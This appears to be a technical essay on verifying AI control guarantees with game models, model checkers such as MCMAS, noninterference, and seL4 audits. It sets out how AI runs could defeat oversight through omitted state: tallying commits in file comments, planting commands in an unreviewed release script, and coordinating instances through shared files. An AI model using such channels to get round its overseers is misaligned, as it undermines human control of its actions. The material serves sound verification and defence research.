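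Whether an agent "can" do something also depends on how ability is defined. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *subjective* ability, where a strategy must succeed from every state the players consider possible, from *objective* ability, where it must succeed only from the actual state. Vester's definition is subjective. Suppose two sound commits have already gone through in the commit game. An agent that always submits harmful code would now succeed with its next commit, so it has the objective ability to get harmful code live. The claim that a memoryless agent cannot do this is still true in the subjective sense, because the same rule would fail at the first commit and the agent can't tell which commit is due.

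For safety, it is cautious to require that the AI lack even objective ability, so that none of its strategies can succeed by luck, and that the overseers have subjective ability, so that they have a strategy that doesn't depend on luck. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) notes that the two kinds of ability coincide when the players know the current state and the goal contains no further ability claims.

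### Omitted information and omitted dynamics

The proof with the deleted numbers works only if the store affects only what the AI can observe. Leaving this kind of state out of a model is an *information omission*. The comment that counts commits and the overseer's calendar are examples. The information need not come from an earlier AI run, as the calendar example shows.

A *dynamics omission* leaves out state that changes which actions are available or what they do. Suppose an overseer reads every commit and releases only sound ones. In the model, releasing a sound commit is always safe, so the overseer can prevent harmful code from going live. In the real project, the release job also runs a clean-up script from a shared folder that nobody reviews. In one run, the agent adds a harmful command to the script. In the next, it submits a sound commit, the overseer releases it, and the job executes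 the command.

If we delete the script's contents from this play, the remaining sequence goes straight from the release of a sound commit to *live*. That is not a play of the model, so the proof fails at that step. The second run didn't need to remember anything or even know that the script existed. The overseer might regain control by also reading the script, but the proof uses a different strategy.

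The same file can cause either kind of omission. The script carries information if only the agent reads it, but it changes the dynamics once the release job executes it. A modeller therefore has to find out which programs use a file, because its contents alone don't show which kind of omission it causes.

Some cases are less obvious:

- A note persuades a later AI run to do something harmful. For a can-prevent claim this is only information, because the claim already allows for every legal action of the AI.
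- A note persuades an AI reviewer to approve a harmful commit. If the reviewer is one of the overseers, the can-prevent guarantee no longer applies, since the reviewer has stopped following the strategy in the proof.
- A growing log fills the disk, and the overseers' monitor can no longer save its records. The model gave the overseers an action that they have now lost, so this is a dynamics omission.
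- A note contains an administrator's password. If the model has no login action, the note adds one, and the omission concerns dynamics. If the model lets the agent type any string, a lucky guess is already a legal play, so the can-prevent claim was false before the note existed.

The password case shows that can-prevent claims are too strict for systems that depend on secrets, because a guess with a negligible chance of success counts the same as any other move. Claims about such systems have to include probabilities. *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations* (2010) studies games that allow claims with probabilities, along with relations for comparing these games.

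| What the model gets wrong | "The AI cannot force a breach" | "The overseers can prevent a breach" |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs can read notes from earlier runs | can fail | survives |
| The AI can read the overseers' plans | can fail | survives |
| The overseers see less than in the model | survives | can fail |
| A later job executes a file that the AI wrote | can fail | can fail |

### Why vacuity detection does not find a missing variable

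A proof about the wrong game gives a *vacuous guarantee*, meaning that the theorem is true but its assumptions don't hold for the deployed system. The system may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) notes that model checkers provide a counterexample when a property fails, but most provide no evidence when it holds. A positive answer can therefore hide an error in the model or the property.

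The standard example of vacuity is the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant". It is true of a system that never sends a request, even if that system could never grant one. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) attributes the usual definition to earlier work by Beer and colleagues. A formula φ is vacuous in a model M if it is true in M and has some part ψ that can be replaced with any other formula without making φ false. In a system without requests, replacing "a grant" with "a fire" would leave the property true.

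*LASA* (2025), a method for generating security properties of chip designs with language models, still uses the same definition of vacuity. It also restates that checking a formula for vacuity takes at most about as long as checking the formula itself, multiplied by the formula's length. Deciding whether one particular part of a formula matters can be harder. When that part occurs several times in a formula of the logic CTL, the problem is co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

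Both senses of "vacuous" involve an implication with a false if-part. In the request example, the if-part is in the formula, and the checker can find that it is false by examining the model. For a vacuous guarantee, the if-part is the claim that the model describes the deployed system, and that claim appears in neither the formula nor the model.

No vacuity test can detect that a model leaves out storage, because the test receives only the model M and the formula φ. For example, two projects might use the same agent, with one wiping all storage after every run and the other keeping it. A modeller who leaves out storage describes both projects with the same M and checks the same φ. The test therefore gives the same answer for both, although the guarantee applies to only one of them.

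In the commit game, the claim that a memoryless agent cannot get harmful code live is not vacuous in the technical sense. Replacing *live* with "a commit is due" makes the claim false, because a commit is due from the start, so *live* affects whether the claim is true. The claim still guarantees nothing for a project that keeps a running count in its comments.

Vacuity detection can help when the modeller included a file but described it badly. Suppose the model has a notes file, but no action ever writes to it. The property "whenever the notes file changes, an overseer gets an alert" would then hold only because the file never changes, and vacuity detection would show that the part about the alert makes no difference to the result.

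### When an omission is sound

One objection is that every model omits something. A game model of a software project leaves out fan speeds and screen colours, and a complete description of the machine would be useless. If every omission made a guarantee vacuous, formal verification would never apply to anything.

The omissions that matter are those that could change the truth of the property being checked. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, give a condition that rules this out for claims about what a group A can ensure. To apply it here, let A be the overseers, M the model, and R a more detailed description of the deployed system. A relation between the states of M and those of R is an *alternating simulation* for the overseers if any two related states have the same labels and always satisfy the following condition:

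1. Choose any moves for the overseers in M.
2. The overseers must have matching moves in R.
3. Whatever the AI and the rest of the environment then do in R,
4. they must have a response in M that leads to a state related to the new state of R.

The initial states must also be related. Since the new states are again related, the matching can continue forever. In effect, the overseers can do at least as well in R as in M, and nothing can happen to them in R that couldn't happen in M.

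The paper proves that such a relation exists exactly when every formula that meets two requirements and is true in M is also true in R. The formula may contain ability claims only about the overseers, and it may use "not" only directly before a label such as *breach*. The can-prevent claim meets both requirements, so if it is proved in M, it also holds in R.

Fan speeds pass this test if they never affect the labels or the moves. So does a notes file that only the AI uses. The clean-up script fails at step 4 because R has a response that leads from the release of a sound commit to *live*, and M has no such response.

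A claim that the AI cannot force an outcome negates an ability claim, so it needs a separate check. Whatever the AI can force in R, it must also be able to force in M, so the simulation has to run from R to M with the AI as the group A. Alur and colleagues prove that a simulation for one group doesn't guarantee the corresponding reverse simulation for everyone else, and that a simulation can hold for each of two groups but fail for their union. In the message game, for example, a shared bit gives neither the reader nor the announcer any new ability to win alone, but it does give them one together. A modeller who tests AI instances one at a time can therefore miss what they can do as a coalition.

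The theorem assumes that all players see the full state, so it can't capture the effect of a file that gives a player new information. Belardinelli and colleagues provide a version for memoryless players with incomplete information. It requires the matching strategies to use the same action in all states that a player can't tell apart. It also adds a condition, which for a single player means that the player must be unable to tell apart any two states of R that correspond to the same state of M.

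Leaving a file out of the model breaks this condition. The model represents both "second commit due, file contains 1" and "second commit due, file contains 2" as *second commit due*, but an agent that reads the file can tell them apart. The model therefore can't support a cannot-force claim about that agent. The can-prevent claim is unaffected because the overseers don't see the file, so they can't tell the two states apart.

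Belardinelli and colleagues overlooked this condition in an earlier conference paper, and their main theorem there was false. Their counterexample uses two games. In one, an agent meets two situations that look the same and has to choose action a in the first and action b in the second. In the other, the two situations look different. The earlier definition treated the games as equivalent, but a memoryless agent can win only the game where the situations look different and would need one bit of memory to win the other.

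Sound omissions can also make an otherwise infeasible proof possible. With the corrected conditions, Belardinelli and colleagues simplified a model of ThreeBallot, a voting protocol without cryptography, and showed that the simplified versions give the voters and coercers the same abilities as the original. A model checker could then handle elections with five voters and two candidates, or with three voters and four candidates. According to the paper, an earlier approach had reported results for at most three voters and two candidates.

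These conditions compare two descriptions, and R, like any description, may itself leave out a disk. Somebody therefore has to inspect the machine, and what they must look for depends on the claim. For a can-prevent claim, they have to establish that nothing the AI stores can be executed, interfere with the overseers' controls or mislead an overseer. They can sometimes do this without listing every file, for example by ensuring that the release job runs only programs from a disk the AI can't write to. For a cannot-force claim that depends on memoryless agents, they have to find every place where one run can leave a difference that another run can observe, including the names of empty folders.

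## Formal methods: putting files and logs into the game model, and what it costs

Once an inspection finds a file that one run can write and another can read, the modeller can add the file to the game model and check the claim again. The additions are small, but the modeller can easily make them in a way that keeps the original mistake, and a faithful model can be too large to check.

### A recipe for adding a store

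Take a game G and a file that can hold k different contents. The modeller makes up to five changes:

1. Add a variable v with k values, so that each state becomes a pair (s, v).
2. Give every player that can change the file some actions that do so. If software writes log lines automatically, put them in the rule for the next state instead, because no player chooses them.
3. Let v keep its value until something changes it. A round may be a whole run of the AI, so the end of a run must not reset v. If there is a clean-up job, add it with the schedule it really has.
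4. For each player that can read the file, let (s, v) and (t, w) look the same only if s and t looked the same before and v = w. For everyone else, v makes no difference to what they see.
5. If some program executes the file, or a monitor needs the disk space it takes up, let v affect which actions are available and where they lead.

With one agent and no clean-up job, the first four steps give the game G[k] from the earlier proof. The recipe also covers shared folders, automatic logs and files that only some players can open.

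Step 4 is easy to forget because a model without it is still legal. Suppose a modeller adds the tally file to the waiting game but leaves the player's observations unchanged. The model grows from seven states to 28. The player can write to the file but not read it, so the model checker still reports that a memoryless player cannot force a win. That result is still wrong for a real player that can open the file, and the mistake is now harder to spot because the file appears in the list of variables.

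Sometimes an agent sees only part of what a store contains. In PRISM, another model checker, the modeller can make an expression observable, such as whether a variable is positive, while keeping the variable's exact value hidden. This could model an agent that can see whether a folder is empty but can't open the files in it.

### The waiting game in MCMAS

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for systems with several agents. SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, lists MCMAS on its *Software* page as actively maintained and gives 1.3.0 as the latest public version. The model below describes the waiting game with a tally file and follows the grammar in SAIL's user manual, *MCMAS v1.2.2*.

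```
Semantics = SingleAssignment;

Agent Environment
  Obsvars:
    first : boolean;
  end Obsvars
  Vars:
    step : 0..6;    -- 0 to 4: s0 to s4; 5: won; 6: lost
    file : 0..3;
  end Vars
  Actions = { none };
  Protocol:
    Other : { none };
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    first = false if first = true;
    step = step + 1 if step < 4 and !(Player.Action = go);
    step = 5 if step = 4 and Player.Action = go;
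    step = 6 if step < 4 and Player.Action = go;
    step = 6 if step = 4 and !(Player.Action = go);
    file = 0 if Player.Action = wait0;
    file = 1 if Player.Action = wait1;
    file = 2 if Player.Action = wait2;
    file = 3 if Player.Action = wait3;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Agent Player
  Lobsvars = { file };
  Vars:
    idle : boolean;
  end Vars
  Actions = { wait0, wait1, wait2, wait3, go };
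  Protocol:
    Other : { wait0, wait1, wait2, wait3, go };
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    idle = true if idle = true;
  end Evolution
end Agent

Evaluation
  won if Environment.step = 5;
end Evaluation

InitStates
  Environment.first = true and Environment.step = 0 and
  Environment.file = 0 and Player.idle = true;
end InitStates

Groups
  solo = { Player };
end Groups

Formulae
  <solo> F won;
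end Formulae
```

The Environment agent holds everything the players share. Every player can see the variables under `Obsvars`, here only `first`, which distinguishes *start* from *later*. A variable under `Vars` is visible only to players that list it in their own `Lobsvars` line. Players can read environment variables but cannot change them directly. To write a 2, the player chooses the action `wait2`, and a rule in the environment then sets `file` to 2.

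The last formula means that the player can ensure a win. Under the manual's definitions, the formula is true of this model if MCMAS runs with the option `-uniform`. If we delete the line `Lobsvars = { file };`, the formula becomes false, even though the player still writes to the file. If we move `file` to `Obsvars` instead, every agent in the model can read it.

Several details of the language affect what such a check proves.

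**The default assumes that players see everything.** Without `-uniform`, a player may act differently in two states that look the same to it, which Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, call an element of "guessing". The formula is then true with or without the `Lobsvars` line, because the player can wait in s₁ and go in s₄. This default is cautious when the claim is that the AI cannot force a breach, but dangerous when the claim is that the overseers can prevent one, because the strategy it finds may depend on variables the overseers can't see.

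**`-uniform` applies to every agent by default.** Using it to check what the overseers can prevent would therefore make the guarantee depend on the AI agents being stateless. The `-ufgroup` option restricts the requirement to a named group, which here should be the overseers.

**A strategy has to work only from the listed initial states.** Vester's definition also requires it to work from any state that a member of the coalition can't tell apart from those. A modeller who wants this stronger guarantee for the overseers can add these states to `InitStates`, because Lomuscio and colleagues' definition requires a single choice of strategies to succeed from every listed state.

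**An agent's own variables are private memory.** They keep their values between rounds, which is why `idle` never changes. The grammar requires every ordinary agent to have at least one variable. A variable that changed could also record other agents' actions, because an agent's update rules may refer to them. In the message game, a modeller could accidentally let the announcer learn the bit this way, even if the real instances have no such connection.

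Without the first line, only one of the environment's update rules takes effect in each round. Some writes would be lost because the rule that advances the game would sometimes be applied instead of the rule that writes the file. The manual has a small example in which the same formula is true under one reading of the update rules and false under the other.

When an ability claim is true, MCMAS can also generate a strategy that achieves the claimed outcome. For a claim about an AI agent, the strategy would show how the agent could use the file.

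### How quickly the model grows

A store of b bits has 2^b possible contents, so adding it to a game multiplies the number of states by up to 2^b. Ten bits can turn a game with 100 states into one with 102,400. A one-kilobyte file has 8,000 bits and about 10^2,408 possible contents, which rules out any method that lists the states one by one.

The multiplier is an upper limit because play may never reach some combinations. In the model above, the file always contains 0 at the start, so play can reach only 25 of the 28 combinations of position and file content.

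MCMAS uses ordered binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent a large set of states compactly, instead of listing every state. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, such techniques have verified systems with 10^25 states and more. However, a game with 100 states passes that number once we add 77 bits of storage, which is less than ten bytes. Some larger models remain manageable because their structure is regular, but there is no reason to expect that of a folder of free text.

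The number of strategies grows even faster than the number of states. The player in the original waiting game has only four memoryless strategies. In the MCMAS model it has five actions, which give it 5² = 25 strategies if it can't read the file. If it can, there are five possible observations (*start* with a 0 in the file, and *later* with any of the four numbers), so it has 5⁵ = 3,125 strategies. With a ten-bit file, the same calculation gives 1,025^1,025, which has more than 3,000 digits. A good algorithm doesn't have to try them all, but MCMAS has an option that reports progress by the number of uniform strategies it has processed.

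Extra storage helps a single player only up to a limit. Suppose that once a breach has happened, the game stays in a breached state. At each moment, the player's past actions and observations leave a set of states possible. If two pasts leave the same set, any plan that ensures a breach after one also ensures it after the other. So the player never needs to remember more than the current set, which it can update using its own action and the next observation.

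A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. The empty set can stand for an unused file, so n bits are enough for any strategy the player could need. In the seven-state waiting game, a kilobyte file lets the player do no more than a seven-bit file would, so a modeller can check the smaller file instead. Two bits are actually enough in that game. For a game with 100 states, the limit is 100 bits. A file that size still has too many possible contents to list, but it is far smaller than the 8,000 bits in a kilobyte.

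### What model checkers can decide

The limit applies to one player. How hard the problem becomes with several players depends mainly on whether their memory has a fixed size. Vester gives the complexity of checking a claim for each kind of strategy:

| Strategies allowed | ATL, players see everything | ATL\*, players see everything | ATL, players see part of the state | ATL\*, players see part of the state |
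|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | polynomial time | PSPACE | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| k memory values | polynomial time | PSPACE | Δ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Any finite memory | polynomial time | 2EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable |
| Perfect recall | polynomial time | 2EXPTIME | undecidable | undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working memory. 2EXPTIME is the class it can solve in time that grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is a polynomial in the size of the input. Vester's entries are exact, meaning that each problem is among the hardest in its class.

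The first two rows are identical, but the k memory values still add to the size of the input because Vester writes k in *unary*, as a string of k marks. A ten-bit store has 1,024 possible contents and therefore adds 1,024 marks, whereas 1,024 in binary has only eleven digits. "Polynomial in the size of the input" thus means polynomial in the number of possible contents, which is exponential in the number of bits. The table also measures a game by the size of its full state-by-state description. An MCMAS file lists variables instead, so a page of text can describe more states than any computer could list.

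Vester's procedure for k memory values also scales badly with the size of the coalition. It guesses a strategy for each member and then builds a combined system whose states consist of a game state and the current memory value of every member. For r members, this multiplies the number of game states by k^r. Ten AI instances with four private memory values each would multiply it by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Vester still counts this as polynomial by treating the number of players as fixed, but someone verifying a system of several hundred agents can't make that assumption.

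The problem is undecidable for three or more players who see only part of the state if the model allows any finite amount of memory, as a modeller might do when they don't know how large the files may become. Vester's proof uses the game in which two teammates wait for a signal and then have to respond with the right sequence of symbols.

The proof starts from an arbitrary Turing machine. A *configuration* is a snapshot of the machine, with the contents of its tape, the position of its head and its internal state. The adversary decides when to send the signal, and whether the second teammate gets it at the same time as the first or one round later. The game then tests the teammates' responses in one of three ways:

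- If both get the signal after the first round, both must respond with the machine's first configuration.
- If both get it at the same time in any later round, their responses must be identical.
- If the second teammate gets it one round later, that teammate must respond with the configuration that follows the first teammate's response.

Neither teammate can see when the other gets the signal, so neither knows which test applies, and both must recite the machine's whole run. After round one, the first teammate must be ready with configuration 1. The second teammate may get the signal one round after the first, so after round two it must be ready with configuration 2. But both may get the signal after round two, so the first teammate must then be ready with configuration 2 too. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

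Teammates with finite memory can keep this up only if the machine eventually repeats a configuration, because from then on they can recite the same sequence of configurations over and over. A program that could always tell whether such teammates have a winning strategy could therefore tell whether any given Turing machine ever repeats a configuration. No program can do this, because it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

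Perfect recall needs a separate proof, because teammates with perfect recall can always win this game. In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (2010), Dima, Enea and Guelev described the result for perfect recall as something people believed, and said they knew of no self-contained proof. Vester cited one in 2013.

A particular system can still be verified, because real disks have a fixed size and the problem is decidable for any fixed k. But a check with k = 16 covers only stores with up to 16 possible contents. If the AI can force a breach at k = 16, the modeller has found an attack and can stop. If it can't, a larger file might still let it, and for teammates with separate information there is no general limit, like the n bits above, at which the modeller could safely stop.

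### Treating the coalition as a single observer

The undecidability proof depends on neither teammate being able to see what the other has seen. Someone who could see both signals would know which test applied, and two short answers would always be enough, the first configuration and the one after it. This suggests that when nobody has fully listed the AI instances' files, a cautious model should assume the instances share everything.

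The logic that Dima, Enea and Guelev introduced makes this assumption. Vester gives each player a separate strategy based on that player's own observations. Here, a coalition A has a single joint strategy, a function

σ : (2^Prop_A)\* → C_A,

where Prop_A is the set of facts that at least one member can observe. The input is the whole history of what the members have observed between them, and the output is an action for each member. The paper interprets this as a "virtual supervisor", which receives every member's observations and tells each member what to do next. It tells them nothing else, so members who later join a different coalition take no extra knowledge with them. The same joint strategy must also work in every situation that the pooled observations can't rule out.

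Dima and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable for this logic, even with perfect recall. Their algorithm replaces each state q with pairs (q, S), where S is the set of states that the coalition's pooled history leaves possible. The limit on a single player's storage uses the same idea. For each pair, the algorithm builds an automaton and tests whether it accepts any tree of possible plays, since an accepted tree describes a joint strategy that achieves the goal. The automaton needs extra bookkeeping because the coalition may reach its goal at different times on plays it cannot tell apart.

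A game with n states may produce as many as n × 2^(n−1) pairs, since q is always in S. For 20 states, that is about ten million pairs. If a formula contains one ability claim inside another, the algorithm splits the states again for the outer claim. But in the waiting game, a player that remembers its past always knows which state it is in, so seven states give only seven pairs.

Pooling is useful for safety because it gives the AI instances at least as much ability as any file could. Suppose the instances can force a breach using files that the model omits. Each action then depends on what some instance observes and on what earlier instances wrote, which depended on their own observations and on older files. A supervisor with all these observations can work out what every file would contain and give each instance the same action. The pooled coalition can therefore force the breach too. So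 a proof that the pooled coalition cannot force a breach also shows that the instances cannot force one with files, folder names, unlimited logs or direct messages.

Perfect recall for each instance alone would not give this protection. In the message game, for example, a supervisor that receives the reader's observation can tell the announcer what to say.

The argument covers every omitted channel that meets these conditions:

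- Everything in the channel comes from members of the coalition. A supervisor doesn't know what is in an overseer's calendar, a note from a human colleague, or a log of events that no instance observed. The modeller has to add such sources to what the coalition can see.
- The coalition includes every AI system that might contribute. If another company's agent also writes to the shared folder, it counts as an outsider until the modeller adds it.
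- The channel starts out empty, or at least holds nothing informative about the current state. Notes from before the first round of the model can reveal things that no member has observed since.
- The channel only carries information. Pooling can't correct a dynamics omission, such as a release job that executes a file an instance has written.

Pooling is too cautious when a system's safety depends on keeping instances apart. Suppose two AI instances on separate machines each hold half of a release code, and a release requires both halves. If the machines share nothing, neither instance can put the code together. The pooled coalition has both halves and can enter the code at once, so the check rejects a system that may be safe. Pooling also ignores message delays, because the supervisor uses all current observations before anyone acts, while an instance may have to wait until the next round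 to read a file.

Any guarantee that depends on the agent forgetting also fails. In the commit game, the agent with perfect recall can count to three and get harmful code live, so the claim that it cannot do so comes out false even for a project that wipes its storage after every run. In the extreme case, the instances together see the entire state. If the players also take turns, the AI is then unable to force a breach only when the overseers can prevent one outright. The modeller might as well have checked whether the overseers can do that, because if they can't, there is no guarantee left to prove.

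Between these extremes, pooling still allows guarantees that depend on something the whole coalition can't see, such as the overseer's secret choice of which branch to review.

MCMAS has no supervisor of this kind, but a modeller can come close by replacing all the AI instances with one agent that chooses every instance's action and sees every variable that any instance can see. This agent also needs a store it can read, because MCMAS strategies depend only on what an agent currently sees. In the message game, the merged agent sees the bit in round two but not in round three, so it would still lose without a store. For a permanent breach in a game with n states, n bits of storage are enough to match the supervisor.

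### When outsiders inform everyone at once

Another way to make the problem decidable is to keep the instances' strategies separate and restrict how information reaches them. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, describe systems in which every fact has an owner, who can change it and decide during play who can see it. For each fact v and agent a, the state records whether a can currently see v. This is close to how file permissions work, and it lets a modeller describe an agent that opens a private folder to one other agent and later closes it.

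In general, checking ability claims about such systems is undecidable too. It becomes decidable if, whenever an agent outside a coalition A lets one member of A see a fact, it lets all members see it. The paper calls these systems *A-cast*. Members may still pass facts to each other privately, and they may start with different information.

The condition works because, once play has begun, outsiders can't give one teammate information that another lacks. Suppose two histories start in the same state and are both possible under the same joint strategy. Suppose also that a chain of histories connects them, and that at each link at least one teammate can't tell one history from the next. The two ends of such a chain may be easy to tell apart in an arbitrary game, but the paper proves that in an A-cast system the team can't distinguish them even by pooling everyone's observations. The algorithm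 can therefore record only each history's initial and current states, which keeps the construction finite.

The problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete in the length of the compact description by facts and owners. Doubly exponential functions are large even for small inputs, so for an input of size 10, 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ already has 309 digits.

The class also excludes many systems of AI agents. It excludes the message game because the opponent shows the bit to the reader but not to the announcer. Coding agents can start with different instructions, since the condition doesn't apply to the initial state, but the system doesn't qualify if a test server outside the coalition sends its results to only one instance. The modeller could treat every instance as receiving every result, but that would again credit the instances with information they may not have.

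The paper's own application is to distance-bounding, a type of security protocol in which a device proves that it is nearby by answering timed challenges quickly. Belardinelli and colleagues model a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn and ask whether a distant, dishonest owner can help an accomplice near the door pass as the owner. The attack counts only if the help works for one session and leaves the accomplice unable to pass in later sessions. It succeeds against this protocol because the owner can hand over the answers for a single session. The accomplice can keep those answers indefinitely, but they are useless in later sessions. To state the property, the modeller has to include both what the accomplice has stored and what it can still do with it, which requires nesting one ability claim inside another.

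Belardinelli and colleagues add that a checker for memoryless strategies could also handle this case, because the model has only finitely many infinite plays and each ends in a loop. The modeller would first have to encode the agents' memory in the model by hand, as in the recipe for files.

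## Audits of verified computer systems: failures from state the model omitted

A modeller can add a file to a game only after noticing that the file matters. Security researchers have faced this problem for more than fifty years. They have proved isolation for real systems, and others have searched verified systems for faults that the proofs missed.

### Confinement begins with a memoryless program

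In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner or anyone else. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program "must be memoryless", which means that it can't keep information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect data when the customer calls it and hand them over when its owner does. Lampson thought this rule was easy to enforce on most systems of the time. He then took it for granted and spent the rest of the note on how a memoryless program can still leak. A language model with fixed weights and a stateless interface satisfies the first rule, but that leaves the rest of his list:

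- *Storage* that the operating system maintains and another program can read, such as a permanent file, or a temporary file whose existence another program can check.
- *Legitimate channels*, meaning outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, because the owner has to receive a copy and the amount could encode something.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication at all, such as the program's effect on the speed of the system.

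One of his storage examples involves a program that can only read. Some systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. On such a system, permission to read can be enough to send a message, because other programs can detect whether the file is open.

A program that never calls any other program cannot leak, but Lampson considered this rule impractical because even an ordinary request to the operating system counts as a call. The alternative is to trust the operating system, list every channel through it and block each one. He warned that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. A suitable code can get a message through any channel with a nonzero effect, though perhaps very slowly. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much a covert channel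 can carry.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) formally defined isolation as *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models*. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, explains in plain language that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other part later sees.

For a deterministic system with starting state s₀, let α be any sequence of actions by everyone, and let run(s₀, α) be the state it leads to. Let purge_A(α) be the same sequence without A's actions, and view_B(s) what B sees in state s. Then A does not interfere with B if, for every α,

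view_B(run(s₀, α)) = view_B(run(s₀, purge_A(α))).

Yesterday's run of the coding agent writes the comment about the payment test in a file, and today's run opens that file and finds the comment. If we delete yesterday's actions, today's run opens the same file and finds no comment. Today's run reads different contents in the two cases, so yesterday's run interferes with it.

Coalition ability concerns what a group can ensure, while noninterference means one party can't affect what another sees. Neither determines the other. Suppose the reader and announcer in the message game share a bit, but their opponent can erase it before the announcer looks. The pair can no longer ensure a win, because the opponent can always erase the bit. Noninterference still fails, because the reader's action changes what the announcer sees if the opponent leaves the bit alone. Conversely, two perfectly isolated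 agents don't interfere with each other, but either might still be able to delete a database by itself.

Noninterference between runs therefore does not guarantee safety, but it can justify a stateless model's assumption that there are no hidden channels. It also requires no limit on anyone's memory, because the definition covers every sequence of actions, however the players chose it.

A second difference is that claims such as "there is never a breach" are about each play separately, so an observer can recognise a violation from one play. But an observer who sees today's run find a comment can't tell from that play alone whether yesterday's run made a difference, and has to compare it with another play. As *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* puts it, simply outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture security properties.

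Noninterference is easily lost when engineers turn a specification into a program. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a specification for a random-number generator that allows any integer as the result. A program that returns a secret number satisfies this specification, because the secret is an integer. Similarly, if a specification let a coding agent choose any branch name, an agent that used the name to record what it learned would satisfy it.

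### The seL4 proof and the state outside it

A *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls when each program runs and what memory it can use. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel enforce a form of noninterference.

At startup, a trusted program divides the machine's memory and the kernel's data into partitions. A policy sets which partitions may send information to which others. The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed rotation with fixed time slices, so nothing a partition does affects which one runs next.

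The property they proved, *nonleakage*, compares two states s and t. Write s ∼ₚ t if everything that partition p may directly learn about is the same in both. (This plays the role of the observation relation in a game model.) Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that the policy allows to influence p over the next n steps from s, including p itself. Nonleakage then means:

if s ∼_q t for the scheduler and for every q in sources(n, s, p), then s′ ∼ₚ t′,

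where s′ and t′ are any states that the system reaches from s and t after n steps. So if two states differ only in a partition that may not send information to p, then p never notices the difference. Murray and colleagues didn't use the version that deletes actions, because every partition can already work out from the fixed schedule how many steps the others have taken. What must stay hidden is what the others' memory contains.

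The proof treats all programs that run after startup as malicious. It assumes they work together, know the kernel's code and can attempt any sequence of instructions. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the programs lacking memory. In this respect it resembles the claim that overseers can prevent a breach.

The proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For instance, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears. A partition that gives up its own permission might therefore detect whether another partition still holds one. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by requiring the startup program to keep a spare copy of every permission that crosses a boundary. Some of the kernel's visible choices also depended on details of its memory that the specification left out. The team had to add these details, and spent about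 23 of the project's 51 person-months making the specification more deterministic.

Several things remained outside the proof:

- The compiler, the hardware, about 450 lines of assembly code and the startup code, all of which the proof assumes to be correct.
- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the kernel. The proof assumes that this feature is off.
- External devices through which partitions could communicate.
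- Timing. The model represents time only coarsely, so the proof says little about channels through shared caches. A partition could also run slightly past its time slice by making a request to the kernel just before the slice ended.

Murray and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case that matches the definition of an omitted channel almost exactly. Engineers move seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage locations inside the processor) and forget to clear them between partitions, so one partition could leave a value there for the next. If the kernel itself never reads these registers, the proof might still go through because the model has no variable for them, but its guarantee would be vacuous for that processor.

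### Bringing the hardware into the model

A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small, fast memory. The data one program leaves there affects how quickly the next program runs, so the next program can learn something about the first by timing itself. Erasing every file between the two runs wouldn't prevent this.

Manufacturers don't specify how long each instruction takes. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) proposes a way to prove claims about timing without that information. It treats the time an instruction takes as f(h), where h is the part of the hardware state that the instruction depends on and f is a fixed but unknown function. If no other program can affect h, then none can affect f(h), whatever f is. This turns a question about time into one about storage, which existing proof methods can handle.

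An operating system can stop programs from leaking information to each other through a shared hardware resource, such as a cache, in two ways. It can give each program its own part of the resource, or it can reset the resource whenever a different program takes over. Heiser and colleagues point out that resetting works only if the programs take turns, so programs that use a resource at the same time need separate parts. The time a reset takes can also leak information, because clearing a cache takes longer when there is more data to write back. The kernel therefore has to wait until a fixed time before starting the next program.

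Buckley and colleagues carried out part of this plan. Since nobody can know the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory, they replaced it with a set of *touched addresses*, which contains every location that a program might access. Their result holds for every sequence of accesses within that set. The set can safely include addresses that the program never accesses, provided that they are inside the program's own partition. A modeller of AI agents could similarly assume that a run may have changed every file it had permission to write to.

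The result shows that the system prevents these timing channels if a kernel model is secure and tracks touched addresses, and if the hardware meets a list of requirements. It covers only one processor core and programs that are not allowed to communicate. Buckley and colleagues had not yet fully connected it to the seL4 proofs.

The attempt still exposed a mistake in an earlier design, which tried to hide the traces of some shared kernel data by loading all of it into the cache at every switch, so that the cache would always look the same. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary memory accesses can reliably put a cache into a known state unless one knows exactly how that cache replaces old data. They now believe that engineers can reduce the shared data until it no longer reveals anything.

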